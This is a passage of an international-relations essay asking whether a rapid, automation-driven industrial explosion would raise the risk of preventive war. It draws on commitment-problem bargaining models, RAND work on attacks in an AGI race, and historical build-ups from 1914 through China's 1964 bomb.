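Drezner (2019) observes that scholars of international relations agree that power is their central concept but not on what it means. One common approach is to ask whether the world has one, two or several great powers. Brooks and Wohlforth (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, argue that this is a deeply flawed way to track changes in power. A state could double its strength several times and still belong to the same category.

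Many statistical studies use the Composite Index of National Capability instead. The index averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. It suited an age of mass armies and heavy industry, but it would be misleading for an automated economy.

Imagine a small automated state and a large state that still relies on human workers:

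| Share of world total | Automated state | Populous state |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.5% | 18% |
| Urban population | 0.5% | 15% |
| Iron and steel production | 30% | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 30% | 10% |
| Military spending | 10% | 10% |
| Military personnel | 0.5% | 12% |
| Index | 11.9% | 12.5% |

These states have nearly equal scores on the index, although the automated one produces three times as much steel. Robot soldiers would not count as military personnel. Military spending would understate the automated state's arsenal if its weapons had become much cheaper to make. Steel and energy figures could overstate it, because the state might be using nearly all of both to build more factories instead of weapons.

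Late data would add to the problem, because the dominant state could think it was still ahead after the rising state had overtaken it. Suppose the rising state's output doubles every year and the dominant state learns of that output six months late. If the latest figures show the rising state at 80 percent of the dominant state's output, the rising state has actually reached about 113 percent, ignoring the dominant state's own growth.

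A government would learn more from how many machine tools and robots its rival was making, how much output the rival was reinvesting and how many weapons it already had. These figures could still be ambiguous, since a rapid rise in robot production might mean that the rival was about to arm, or only that it was building power stations.

### Whether speed makes parity safer

If rough equality is the dangerous condition, a fast transition might be safer because it would soon be over. In the earlier example, the rising state spends about nine years near parity if it has a five-point growth lead, but only about eight months if its output doubles every year. If the risk of war near parity were 5 percent a year in both cases, the total risk of war would be about 37 percent in the slow transition and 3 percent in the fast one.

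That comparison assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which seems unlikely. A government chooses when to fight, and it may act sooner if it knows it has only a few months left. The fast transition would be as dangerous as the slow one if the yearly risk rose from 5 to 50 percent.

Kim and Morrow's more basic reason for doubt is that parity may not be special. In their model, a foreseeable shift has the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. A declining state that expected to be overtaken would not wait for parity to decide what to do. In the fast case, the danger might therefore begin when the dominant state first understood how quickly its rival could grow.

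History suggests that dominant powers often fail to stop challengers while they still can. Duan's *Power transition in process* argues that they have trouble telling which state will become a serious rival, and that a rising state may accommodate them at first to avoid provoking hostility. A fast rise would leave them even less time to identify a rival. But governments that had already read forecasts of an industrial explosion might suspect one sooner, and might also mistake an ordinary building boom for one.

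A dominant state that did recognise the threat might still gain little from attacking. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars returned to their pre-war growth path in less than two decades. An automated economy might recover much faster. If its output doubled every year, an attack that destroyed three-quarters of its factories would set it back by two doublings, or about two years. The attacker would gain more by occupying the country or destroying something hard to replace, such as its chip plants, but occupation would mean a far larger war.

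A compressed transition would therefore probably shorten the dangerous period near parity and bring forward the danger that arises when the dominant state expects parity. The total risk could rise or fall, depending on how early the dominant state noticed its rival's growth and whether it thought a war could keep that rival weaker. The historical tests do not settle either question.

### Assumptions that automation would break

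Organski expected growth to slow once an economy had modernized, but automated factories would give rich states another period of rapid growth. The order in which states rose would then depend on when they automated.

Organski and Kugler also expected the most populous states to have the greatest potential for power, which limits the number of possible challengers. If Binder is right that automation would let small countries outgun populous ones, more states could become challengers. Governments would still differ in how well they direct resources to national purposes, which Organski and Kugler regarded as a separate source of power.

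Organski gave alliances little weight because he thought internal growth mattered more. Rapid growth would strengthen his case in one respect, because an ally would delay parity for less time. Suppose the dominant state gains an ally that has half its output and grows at the same rate. If the rising state grows five percentage points faster than they do, the ally delays parity by about eight years. If the rising state's output doubles every year and its rivals grow at 3 percent, the delay is only about seven months.

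But allies could have a much larger effect if they controlled something the rising state needed to grow. Suppose they withheld chips and machine tools, so that the rising state's output doubled every two years instead of every year. If it started with a quarter of its rival's output, it would reach parity in about 4.4 years instead of 2.1. An ally that made chip-making equipment could therefore delay the transition longer than an ally that only added a large economy.

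## When does a fast power shift make war look better than waiting?

A declining state can look for a settlement instead of fighting. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should leave both better off than a war would. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) calls the failure to reach one the inefficiency puzzle of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered three explanations. States may hide how strong or determined they are, fight over something they can't divide, or be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

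Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are a problem of trust. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction, if each believed the other would accept the result. That leaves hidden information and the commitment problem as explanations for war. Better intelligence can solve only the first, and it sometimes makes war more likely. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 because it was more certain of what Hitler wanted.

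A commitment problem arises when power shifts quickly. An industrial explosion might cause such a shift, but only if AI could replace human labour, which it cannot yet do. The numbers below illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

### The declining state's choice

Suppose two states dispute a prize, such as a territory, that pays 1 unit of benefit each period. Both value a unit received next period at δ units now, where the discount factor δ is less than one. Owning the whole prize forever is then worth

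V = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, V is 10.

In Fearon's model, which Powell restates, a war settles the dispute for good and the winner takes everything. In the version used here, winning is worth V, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by d and its rival's by r. The declining state would win with probability q if it fought now and q′ if it fought next period, so its expected payoff from attacking now is qV − d.

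The value of waiting depends on what the rising state will accept next period. By then it could expect (1 − q′)V − r from a war, and it won't settle for less. The declining state can therefore keep at most the rest of V, which is q′V + r. In the current period, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. The declining state attacks if

qV − d > 1 + δ(q′V + r)

The rising state would like to promise more than the right-hand side, since war would hurt it too. But it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, and the declining state knows this.

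Let δ be 0.9 and let war cost each side 1 unit. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 percent in one period, attacking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 4.6, so the declining state attacks. If the same fall is spread evenly over ten periods, its chance of winning next period is still 66 percent, and waiting is worth at most 7.84. Waiting is then better in the first period and at every later date, so the two states stay at peace.

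Higher losses from war also keep the peace. If the declining state would lose 5 units instead of 1 by fighting, attacking before the sudden fall is worth only 2, while waiting could still be worth 4.6.

Rearranging the condition shows what has to outweigh what:

δ(q − q′)V > (1 − q) + d + δr

The left side is the value the declining state loses because its chance of winning falls. The right side is the costs of war to both sides, plus the rival's expected share of the prize this period, which the rival could give up to avoid war. With the first set of numbers, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 2.2. A fall of more than about 24 percentage points in the declining state's chance of winning in one period would be enough to cause war. This matches Powell's general condition that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting.

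### Slower shifts and delayed wars

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it can miss a shift that takes several periods. Krainin (2015) shows that a relatively slow shift can also cause preventive war if it persists.

Suppose the fall from 70 to 30 percent takes two periods, with the odds at 50 percent in between. The one-period comparison favours waiting both times, by 6.4 to 6 and then by 4.6 to 4. But the figure of 6.4 is right only if the declining state gets a settlement worth 6 in the next period, and the most its rival can credibly offer then is 4.6. The declining state should instead count everything it could get by waiting, which is at most the whole prize for two periods and then what its weaker position allows. That is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 4, or 5.14, which is less than the 6 it expects from war now, so it attacks at once.

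| Periods in which the odds fall from 70 to 30 percent | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting could be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.60 | War |
| 2 | 6 | 5.14 | War |
| 3 | 6 | 5.63 | War |
| 4 | 6 | 6.06 | Peace |
| 10 | 6 | 7.64 | Peace |

The last figure is a little below the earlier 7.84 because it includes the later periods as well as the next one. If a period is a year, a three-year transition leads to war in this example, but a ten-year one does not.

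These results depend heavily on how much governments care about the future. If δ is 0.97 instead of 0.9, the whole prize is worth 33.3 units. Suppose each side still loses a tenth of that by fighting. Attacking is then worth 20 and waiting through a ten-year transition is worth at most 18.6, so the ten-year transition now leads to war as well. A thirty-year transition remains peaceful, because waiting could be worth almost 25.

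The speed of a power shift hardly matters to governments that value the future almost as much as the present. In Powell's version of the model, where war destroys a fraction of the prize, such governments would fight over a 40-point fall if war destroyed less than about 29 percent of the prize's value. Speed therefore matters most when governments are fairly impatient. A government that fears permanent subordination might also fight over a slow shift.

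Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the declining state knows that its chance of winning a war will stay at 70 percent for two more periods and then drop suddenly to 30 percent. It waits until just before the drop to attack, because both sides gain by putting off the costs of war.

An industrial explosion could have a similar pattern, because the first doubling would probably be the slowest. The temptation to attack might be strongest near the end of that slow period. But armed forces need time to prepare, and nobody would know exactly when growth would speed up, so a government afraid of missing its chance might attack early.

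### When states choose to shift power

In the example, power shifts by itself, as it might when one country industrialises later than another. But states also change the balance by deciding to build weapons, make concessions or hold back from an attack.

Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can create a commitment problem. If whichever side attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. The state's chance of winning would then drop from 60 to 40 percent, just as if its rival had suddenly grown stronger. With these odds, patient states cannot keep a settlement if war would destroy less than a sixth of what they are fighting over.

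Concessions can have the same effect when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. For example, a state might be willing to sell its rival chip-making machines but worry that the rival would then be strong enough to demand more. Powell finds that a single concession causes war in this way only if it changes the odds of victory by a large amount. If war destroyed a tenth of the prize, the change would have to be at least 11 percentage points. States can usually split a large concession into a series of smaller ones, although some industrial assets are hard to divide.

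War can also look attractive to a state that could keep up with its rival, if keeping up costs too much. Suppose the state in the example could hold its odds at 70 percent by spending 0.3 units on weapons every period. Over time, this would cost it 3 of the 10 units that the prize is worth, leaving 7 for the two states to divide, whereas a war would cost them 2 and leave 8. No division of 7 units can give both states as much as they expect from fighting, so one of them attacks even though the balance of power never changes. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war from the commitment problem.

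Hidden build-ups can also lead to war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state which can see its rival's military investments can usually deter large ones by threatening to attack. If it can't see them, the rival may be tempted to arm secretly and finish before the state can respond. Knowing this, the state may attack on suspicion alone.

Suppose the declining state in the example expects a settlement worth 7 if its rival is not secretly arming. If the rival is arming, the declining state's odds will fall to 30 percent next period and waiting is worth at most 4.6. Attacking is worth 6 either way. The declining state does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a secret build-up is more than about 42 percent, so it might attack even when the rival is probably not arming.

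### Ways to avoid the choice

The rising state could try to reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why states don't do this, since they often negotiate over weapons, troop positions and demilitarised zones. In his basic model, two states with full information divide both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. They never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift would have been.

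In the sudden case above, the declining state would accept a fall from 70 to about 46 percent. If the rising state gave up the rest of its expected gain, it would end up with about 4 units instead of the 2 it could expect from a war. Both sides would also have to trust that the rising state had given up the capability and couldn't quickly get it back.

Chadefaux identifies third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility (how easily one kind of resource can serve as another) as obstacles to such bargains. His basic model assumes that the resources states trade away are useful only for winning wars. But automated factories would also make cars, houses and medical equipment, so a state that gave them up would lose much more than weapons. The factories' owners and workers in related industries would object. The state would also become weaker relative to every other rival, including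 those that offered nothing in return.

Liu and Wen (2021) argue in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* that a rising state can also make war less profitable for the winner by keeping trade barriers it would otherwise remove. The barriers shrink the market that the two states dispute. If they would remain after a war, the declining state has less to gain from fighting, while peace offers the prospect of a larger market later.

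Suppose a barrier reduces the prize in the example from 1 unit a period to 0.6. Attacking is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2. If the declining state waits, it can take 0.6 this period and keep up to 4 units after the barrier comes down, which together are worth 4.2 now. The barrier therefore prevents the war. The resulting peace is less efficient than free trade, but both sides do better than they would by fighting.

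Liu and Wen developed this argument for trade wars and illustrated it with American trade relations with China since 1972. They say it can also apply to military conflict. In a compressed transition, however, the incentive it describes would probably be weak protection against war, because a government that expected its rival to threaten its survival would care much less about the size of the market it might win.

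The declining state could also slow its rival down. Liu and Wen cite a model by Schram in which low-level conflict, or "hassling", delays a power shift enough to make a larger war unnecessary. In the example, if the odds fell over five periods instead of three, the value of waiting would rise from 5.63 to 6.46. The declining state could use up almost half a unit on harassment and still prefer waiting to war. This assumes that the rising state doesn't retaliate or mistake the harassment for the start of an invasion.

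Borrowing might also help. The commitment problem is partly one of timing, because the rising state will have plenty to give later but can give only this period's prize now. Liu and Wen report a result by Krainin and colleagues that the problem can disappear if rival states have access to capital markets. A rising state could presumably borrow against its future income and pay the declining state immediately. In the sudden case it would need to raise at least 1.4 units, more than the disputed prize yields in a whole period. Lenders would have to believe that its economy would grow as predicted and that it would repay them once it was powerful.

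### Testing the argument statistically

The theory concerns how much stronger leaders expect an adversary to become, but most data record the power that states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, point out that this has made the theory hard to test, and they develop an empirical model to address the problem.

Classifying wars only by observed power shifts would miss some that leaders started because they expected a shift. If a state destroys a rival's new weapons factories, the rival may never grow stronger, and a historian who looked only at later power would see no shift. A leader may also attack because of a mistaken forecast of a rival's growth.

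Leaders' expectations about future power will be harder to estimate for an industrial explosion than for past transitions. In the past, a forecaster could often make a reasonable guess about a state's strength in five years from its recent growth and military spending. That method would not capture the fear of a leader who believed that factories were about to start doubling every year. A statistical link between expected power shifts and war would support the general mechanism, but the effect might be much larger or smaller when expectations depend on an untested technology.

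### Preventive attack in a race for AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this literature to AGI. They ask what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for international stability, leaving aside whether developers can build it. The research organisation RAND published their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

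The framework has four variables. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them from the RAND version in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Each variable has a rough counterpart in the model above.

| Variable in the RAND study | Counterpart in the model |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the expected shift in power | How far and how fast q falls |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | The chance that an attack succeeds and how long its effects last |
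| Costs of preventive strategies | d, including the cost of retaliation |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival | The assumption that the rival will use all its new bargaining power |

The last row is the study's largest departure from the simple model, in which a stronger rival demands everything it can get. Real governments distinguish between rivals. Britain worried much less about American growth than about German growth, and a government that trusts its rival may accept a large shift without considering war.

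Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

One possible reason, based on the model, is that a state that is ahead can have both a stronger motive to attack and smaller losses from war. As an invented example, suppose a state with the only AGI would win a war with 90 percent probability, but with only 50 percent once its rival had AGI too. If its new weapons reduced its losses from war to half a unit, attacking would be worth 8.5 units and waiting at most 6.4. A state without AGI might expect its chance of winning to fall from 50 to 20 percent, but it could lose 3 units in a war against a strong opponent. Attacking would then be worth 2 units and waiting up to 3.7.

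### What leaders believe

According to the passages Clark quotes, a preventive attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It is most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders may think they have time to catch up.

Clark thinks people who advise governments about AI face a dilemma. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but it could also make them more willing to attack. The same applies to forecasts of an industrial explosion, which predict both explosive growth and a lasting lead. These forecasts can influence a government before anyone has built a self-expanding factory.

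The 42 percent threshold for attacking on suspicion applied to a declining state that was unsure whether its rival was secretly arming. The calculation is the same if the state can see exactly what its rival is doing and doubts only that the technology will work. Given the same intelligence reports, a leader who gives an industrial explosion a 10 percent chance would wait, while one who gives it a 60 percent chance would attack.

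Some evidence from exercises suggests that beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants don't face the consequences of a real war, so the exercises are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

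Rivals may also hold different beliefs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, observes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that current language models will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government has less reason to attack a rival's AI laboratories. But if it were wrong, it might not change its mind until little time remained and the expected shift was large.

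Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make these misjudgements more or less likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on both sides. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so quick and transparent progress could be stabilising. Miles Brundage argues, by contrast, that competition at such speed encourages states and companies to neglect safety and could itself provoke violence. Karl Mueller emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

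Kreps's argument is strongest if the uncertainty ends with reassuring news. In the commitment problem, two states may fight because they correctly understand how quickly power is shifting. Clearer information would prevent attacks based on exaggerated fears, but it could also lead a state that had underestimated its decline to attack.

### Factories instead of software

Burdette and Demelash's judgement concerns AGI, and some of their reasons would change if the immediate threat were a rapidly growing industrial base. Rival governments could see factories more easily than progress in software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, contrast AI with nuclear technology, which requires observable infrastructure with few other uses. Automated industry would fall somewhere between the two, because its plants would be visible but might make tractors one month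 and armoured vehicles the next.

Easier observation would reduce the risk of attacks based only on suspicion. It might also deter a build-up, if the rising state knew that others would notice and might respond. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Industrial output provides more natural thresholds, such as the point when a rival's production of robots or machine tools overtakes one's own. But a visible threshold could also serve as a deadline. Generals could plan an attack around it, and politicians could more easily explain the danger to the public.

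Physical growth would also usually give more warning than a sudden improvement in software. Because the first doubling would be slow, a declining state might have time to start automating too, and its odds might then never fall far enough to make war attractive.

The model treats war as final, so it may overstate what an attack on factories would achieve. In the sudden case, the declining state loses 0.4 units each period when it falls from 70 to 30 percent, and preventing that forever is worth 3.6 units now. If the rival's output doubles every year, destroying three-quarters of its factories delays it by only two years. That delay is worth about 0.7 units, so a strike that lost the attacker even one unit would not be worthwhile. If the attacker destroyed chip plants that took five years to replace, the delay would be worth about 1.5 units.

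Software is also hard to destroy, because an attack on a data centre leaves copies of the AI intact elsewhere. Clark quotes the RAND study's advice that countries should disperse and harden their data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. The RAND essay estimates that hitting a rival's AI industry would mean striking hundreds of targets, and that neither the United States nor China could do this without nuclear weapons. This is an objection to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose sabotage as a standing deterrent. A complete industrial base would have many more targets, although an attacker could concentrate on a few scarce inputs.

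The likely attacker might also depend on the kind of lead. A monopoly on AGI could end as soon as a rival trained or stole a similar system, so the leader would have a reason to act before that happened. An industrial lead is more durable. If output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start keeps producing four times as much as its rival once both are growing, so it has little reason to start a preventive war.

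If each state's chance of winning a war equalled its share of their combined output, the follower's chance would fall from 50 to 20 percent over those two years. With δ at 0.9 and war reducing each side's payoff by 1 unit, attacking at the start would be worth 4 to the follower and waiting up to 4.3, so it would narrowly prefer to wait. A slightly smaller loss from war or a more patient government could reverse that. For factories, an attack to prevent dominance might therefore be more likely than an attack to preserve it. Burdette and Demelash rank the two the other way round for AGI.

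Their view that war is improbable in absolute terms still seems reasonable for great powers with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, waiting is safer for a declining nuclear power, and war is more dangerous for an attacker. This situation is closer to the case with a war cost of 5 units, in which the declining state accepts even a sudden fall in its odds, than to the case with a cost of 1.

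A small rising state without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed, since a larger neighbour could bomb its factories and expect little retaliation. The neighbour would also have reason to attack before the new factories produced enough weapons for the state to defend them. A nuclear-armed ally could deter the attack only if it committed to defending the state before the neighbour decided to strike.

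## How did rivals respond to rapid build-ups in the past?

Several great powers since 1900 have faced a rival that was arming quickly. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war partly because they expected to be weaker later. Britain and France let Germany rearm in the 1930s. The United States let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons, although American officials discussed attacking both. These governments left detailed records, so historians can compare what leaders expected with what happened.

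### Russia before 1914

Russia lost most of its navy in its war with Japan in 1904–05, and the revolution that followed left its army in no state to fight Germany. Russia recovered quickly, and by 1913 it was spending at least as much on its armed forces as Germany. Its Great Programme, which became law in the summer of 1914, aimed to add about 470,000 soldiers to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of roughly 40 percent. At that rate the army would have doubled in about six years.

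Russian railways also worried German planners. Germany's war plan relied on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its army in the west. Russia was using French loans to build lines that would cut its assembly time from about 30 days to 18, and the German plan would then no longer work. Across Europe, the six great powers together raised their military spending by about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913, mainly for their armies.

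German leaders could read about the Russian plans in newspapers. Lambi, in *Epilogue Conclusions*, writes that the German army saw 1914 as the chance for a preventive war it had advocated since 1912. It thought that the Russian army lacked confidence, that a change in the length of military service had temporarily weakened the French army, and that German artillery was better than that of either country. According to one German memorandum, an attack on Germany was unlikely, but Germany had no reason to avoid a conflict while it could still expect to win quickly. The foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that the chief of the General Staff had urged him to bring about a war before Russia finished arming.

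The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted this pressure because he thought a great war would solve none of Germany's problems. By mid-1914 he was less sure. Relations with Russia had worsened, Germany's only reliable ally, Austria-Hungary, was in crisis, and he had secret reports of talks between Russia and Britain. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the Austrian heir in June, Germany promised Austria its full support against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene.

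Historians still disagree about how far fear of Russia explains that promise. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war for European dominance and used the crisis to get one. Marc Trachtenberg, whose view is discussed in a review from the international history forum H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that Germany fought a preventive war. But he finds that Russian and French leaders were thinking in similar terms, so he doesn't think this motive makes Germany primarily responsible.

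In *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (1914-1918-Online), the historian Eric Brose sides with scholars who think the race between armies helped cause the First World War. He adds that the naval race between Britain and Germany drew Britain in and so turned a European war into a world war. A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine argues instead that the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate each other drove the arms race.

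The German records are good evidence that fear of Russian growth made leaders readier to risk war. They are weaker evidence that this fear alone would have caused one, since the generals had been asking for war since 1912 and did not get it until the assassination led to a crisis.

### Soviet industrialisation, 1928 to 1941

Soviet steel production rose from 4.3 million tonnes in 1928 to 18.3 million in 1940, doubling about every six years. Arms production grew faster. Soviet factories built about 900 aircraft in 1930 and 10,600 in 1940, with output doubling in just under three years on average. Tank production rose from about 170 in 1930 to 3,000 in 1932. The government paid for this by holding down consumption and taking grain from the countryside, where millions starved in 1932 and 1933. Stalin told factory managers in 1931 that the country was 50 or 100 years behind its rivals and had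 ten years to catch up.

Foreign governments could see much of the new Soviet industry because their own companies were helping to build it. American engineers designed the Stalingrad tractor factory and the Magnitogorsk steelworks, and during the Depression few governments wanted to turn away such orders. Foreigners knew much less about the army that the factories supplied.

Japan had the most immediate reason to worry about the Soviet build-up, because its occupation of Manchuria in 1931 gave it a long border with the Soviet Union. Its army minister, Araki Sadao, wanted to be ready for war by 1936, before reinforcements and industry made the Soviet Far East too strong to attack. Other officers thought Japan should first build up its own industry, and they prevailed. In 1939 the Red Army defeated a Japanese force in a border battle at Khalkhin Gol, and in April 1941 the two countries signed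 a neutrality pact.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Most historians attribute the invasion mainly to Hitler's long-standing aim of conquering land in the east and his hope that Britain would give up once the Soviet Union had fallen. Dale Copeland puts more weight on Hitler's fear of Soviet growth. Few historians accept the writer Viktor Suvorov's claim that Stalin was about to attack Germany.

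German planners badly underestimated Soviet strength. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote in August 1941 that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Better intelligence might have discouraged the invasion, because German leaders attacked partly in the belief that the Soviet Union was weak. Their predecessors in 1914, by contrast, had feared that Russia would become too strong to defeat.

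### German rearmament and the closing window

When Hitler took power in January 1933, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned an air force. Military spending rose from about 1 percent of national output in 1933 to nearly 20 percent in 1938. German factories built 368 aircraft in 1933 and 8,295 in 1939. Aircraft production doubled every 1.3 years on average, although it barely changed between 1936 and 1938.

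Britain and France knew early on that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, and Hitler himself announced the new air force and conscription in March 1935. The two governments were less sure how large the build-up was. British intelligence underestimated the German air force until about 1936 and then overestimated it.

Some historians think that the Polish leader Józef Piłsudski proposed a preventive war against Germany to France in 1933, while others find no good evidence that he did. France's clearest opportunity to act against Germany came in March 1936, when Germany sent about 20,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles had demilitarised. French commanders estimated that Germany had almost 300,000 men there, because they counted police and party formations, and said they could not respond without mobilising. With an election due within weeks and no support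 from Britain, the French government only protested.

By the time of the Munich crisis in September 1938, British ministers feared that German bombers would devastate London. Their military advisers told them that Britain would be better defended if war came later. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders understood the German threat and made concessions to gain time to rearm. Britain built about 2,800 aircraft in 1938 and 15,000 in 1940, doubling its output every ten months and overtaking Germany.

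It is harder to say whether the delay helped Britain more than Germany. Germany took over Czechoslovakia's arms industry in March 1939, and three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France the next year relied heavily on Czech tanks. Britain and France also lost a well-armed potential ally.

Hitler saw that Germany's military lead would not last. In November 1937, according to a record by his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its weapons would be ageing by then and its rivals would have rearmed. In August 1939 he told them that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. The historian A. J. P. Taylor doubted that the Hossbach record described a real plan, but Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that shortages of steel and foreign currency, along with British and French rearmament, made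 an early war more attractive to Hitler.

Germany armed fastest in the 1930s and also started the war. Levy's theory of preventive war, which links war to the fear of decline, would usually apply to Britain and France, which were losing ground after 1933. But a state that builds up rapidly can also fear decline once its rivals begin to respond.

### American shipbuilding and Japan's decision

In July 1940, a month after France surrendered, the US Congress authorised a 70 percent expansion of the navy. Japan had about 70 percent of American naval strength in late 1941, but its planners calculated that this would fall to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944 as the new American ships entered service. This shift was about as fast as a compressed power transition, but it was a shift only in armed force, because the United States was turning existing latent power into ships.

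Oil gave Japan's leaders a second deadline. In July 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon stopped the oil shipments that met about four-fifths of Japan's needs. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt intended a complete embargo or lower officials turned a flexible measure into one.

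Japan's leaders expressed little confidence in victory at the conferences that decided on war, the records of which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, said in September 1941 that Japan was getting weaker while its enemies were getting stronger. He thought Japan had a chance of winning if it fought soon, but that the chance would disappear with time. Japan could have recovered its oil supply by withdrawing from China, but the army refused to give up a war in which so many of its soldiers had died. Japan's leaders hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the United States would then accept a settlement.

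Naval warfare made an early attack more tempting. *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a book on a possible war between the United States and China, explains that a sunken warship takes all its weapons with it and that repairing a damaged one can take years. The first side to attack effectively can therefore gain a lasting advantage. Japan damaged the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and won a series of battles over the next few months. In June 1942 the Americans did the same to Japan at Midway, where a smaller American fleet sank four Japanese carriers and lost one.

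Japan's forecast of American production was correct or too low. American factories built about 12,800 aircraft in 1940 and 96,300 in 1944, doubling output every 1.4 years. In 1943, the US Navy commissioned 15 fleet and light carriers, compared with the ten carriers Japan had at the start of the war.

*Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* notes that American industry began mobilising 18 to 24 months before the country entered the war, partly to supply Britain. Even so, the country's first year at war was disorderly. Some shipyards hoarded enough steel for 18 months while others lacked the steel to finish escort ships. The government tried to track 36 critical materials, but the paperwork overwhelmed manufacturers and the armed services ignored the limits. It then switched to a simpler system that rationed only steel, aluminium and copper. The episode suggests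 that a state with plenty of factories can still lose months deciding how to divide materials among them.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946 and 170 in 1949, so its stockpile doubled about every eight and a half months. No other state had any until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. For four years, American leaders could have attacked the Soviet Union without facing nuclear retaliation.

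According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945 and influenced military planning. But it conflicted with a strong American belief that the country should never strike first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, openly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

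An attack also looked unlikely to succeed. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Red Army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe.

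American leaders also thought they had more time. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had exploded one three weeks earlier. This mistake probably reduced the pressure to attack, and it meant that the American nuclear monopoly ended before most officials thought they had to make a decision.

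### China's bomb, 1964

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the United States considered responding. In December 1960 American intelligence estimated that the first test would most likely come in 1963. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the decade.

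Kennedy first wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman tried to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that a senior official referred to an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing that Washington and Moscow would arrange together.

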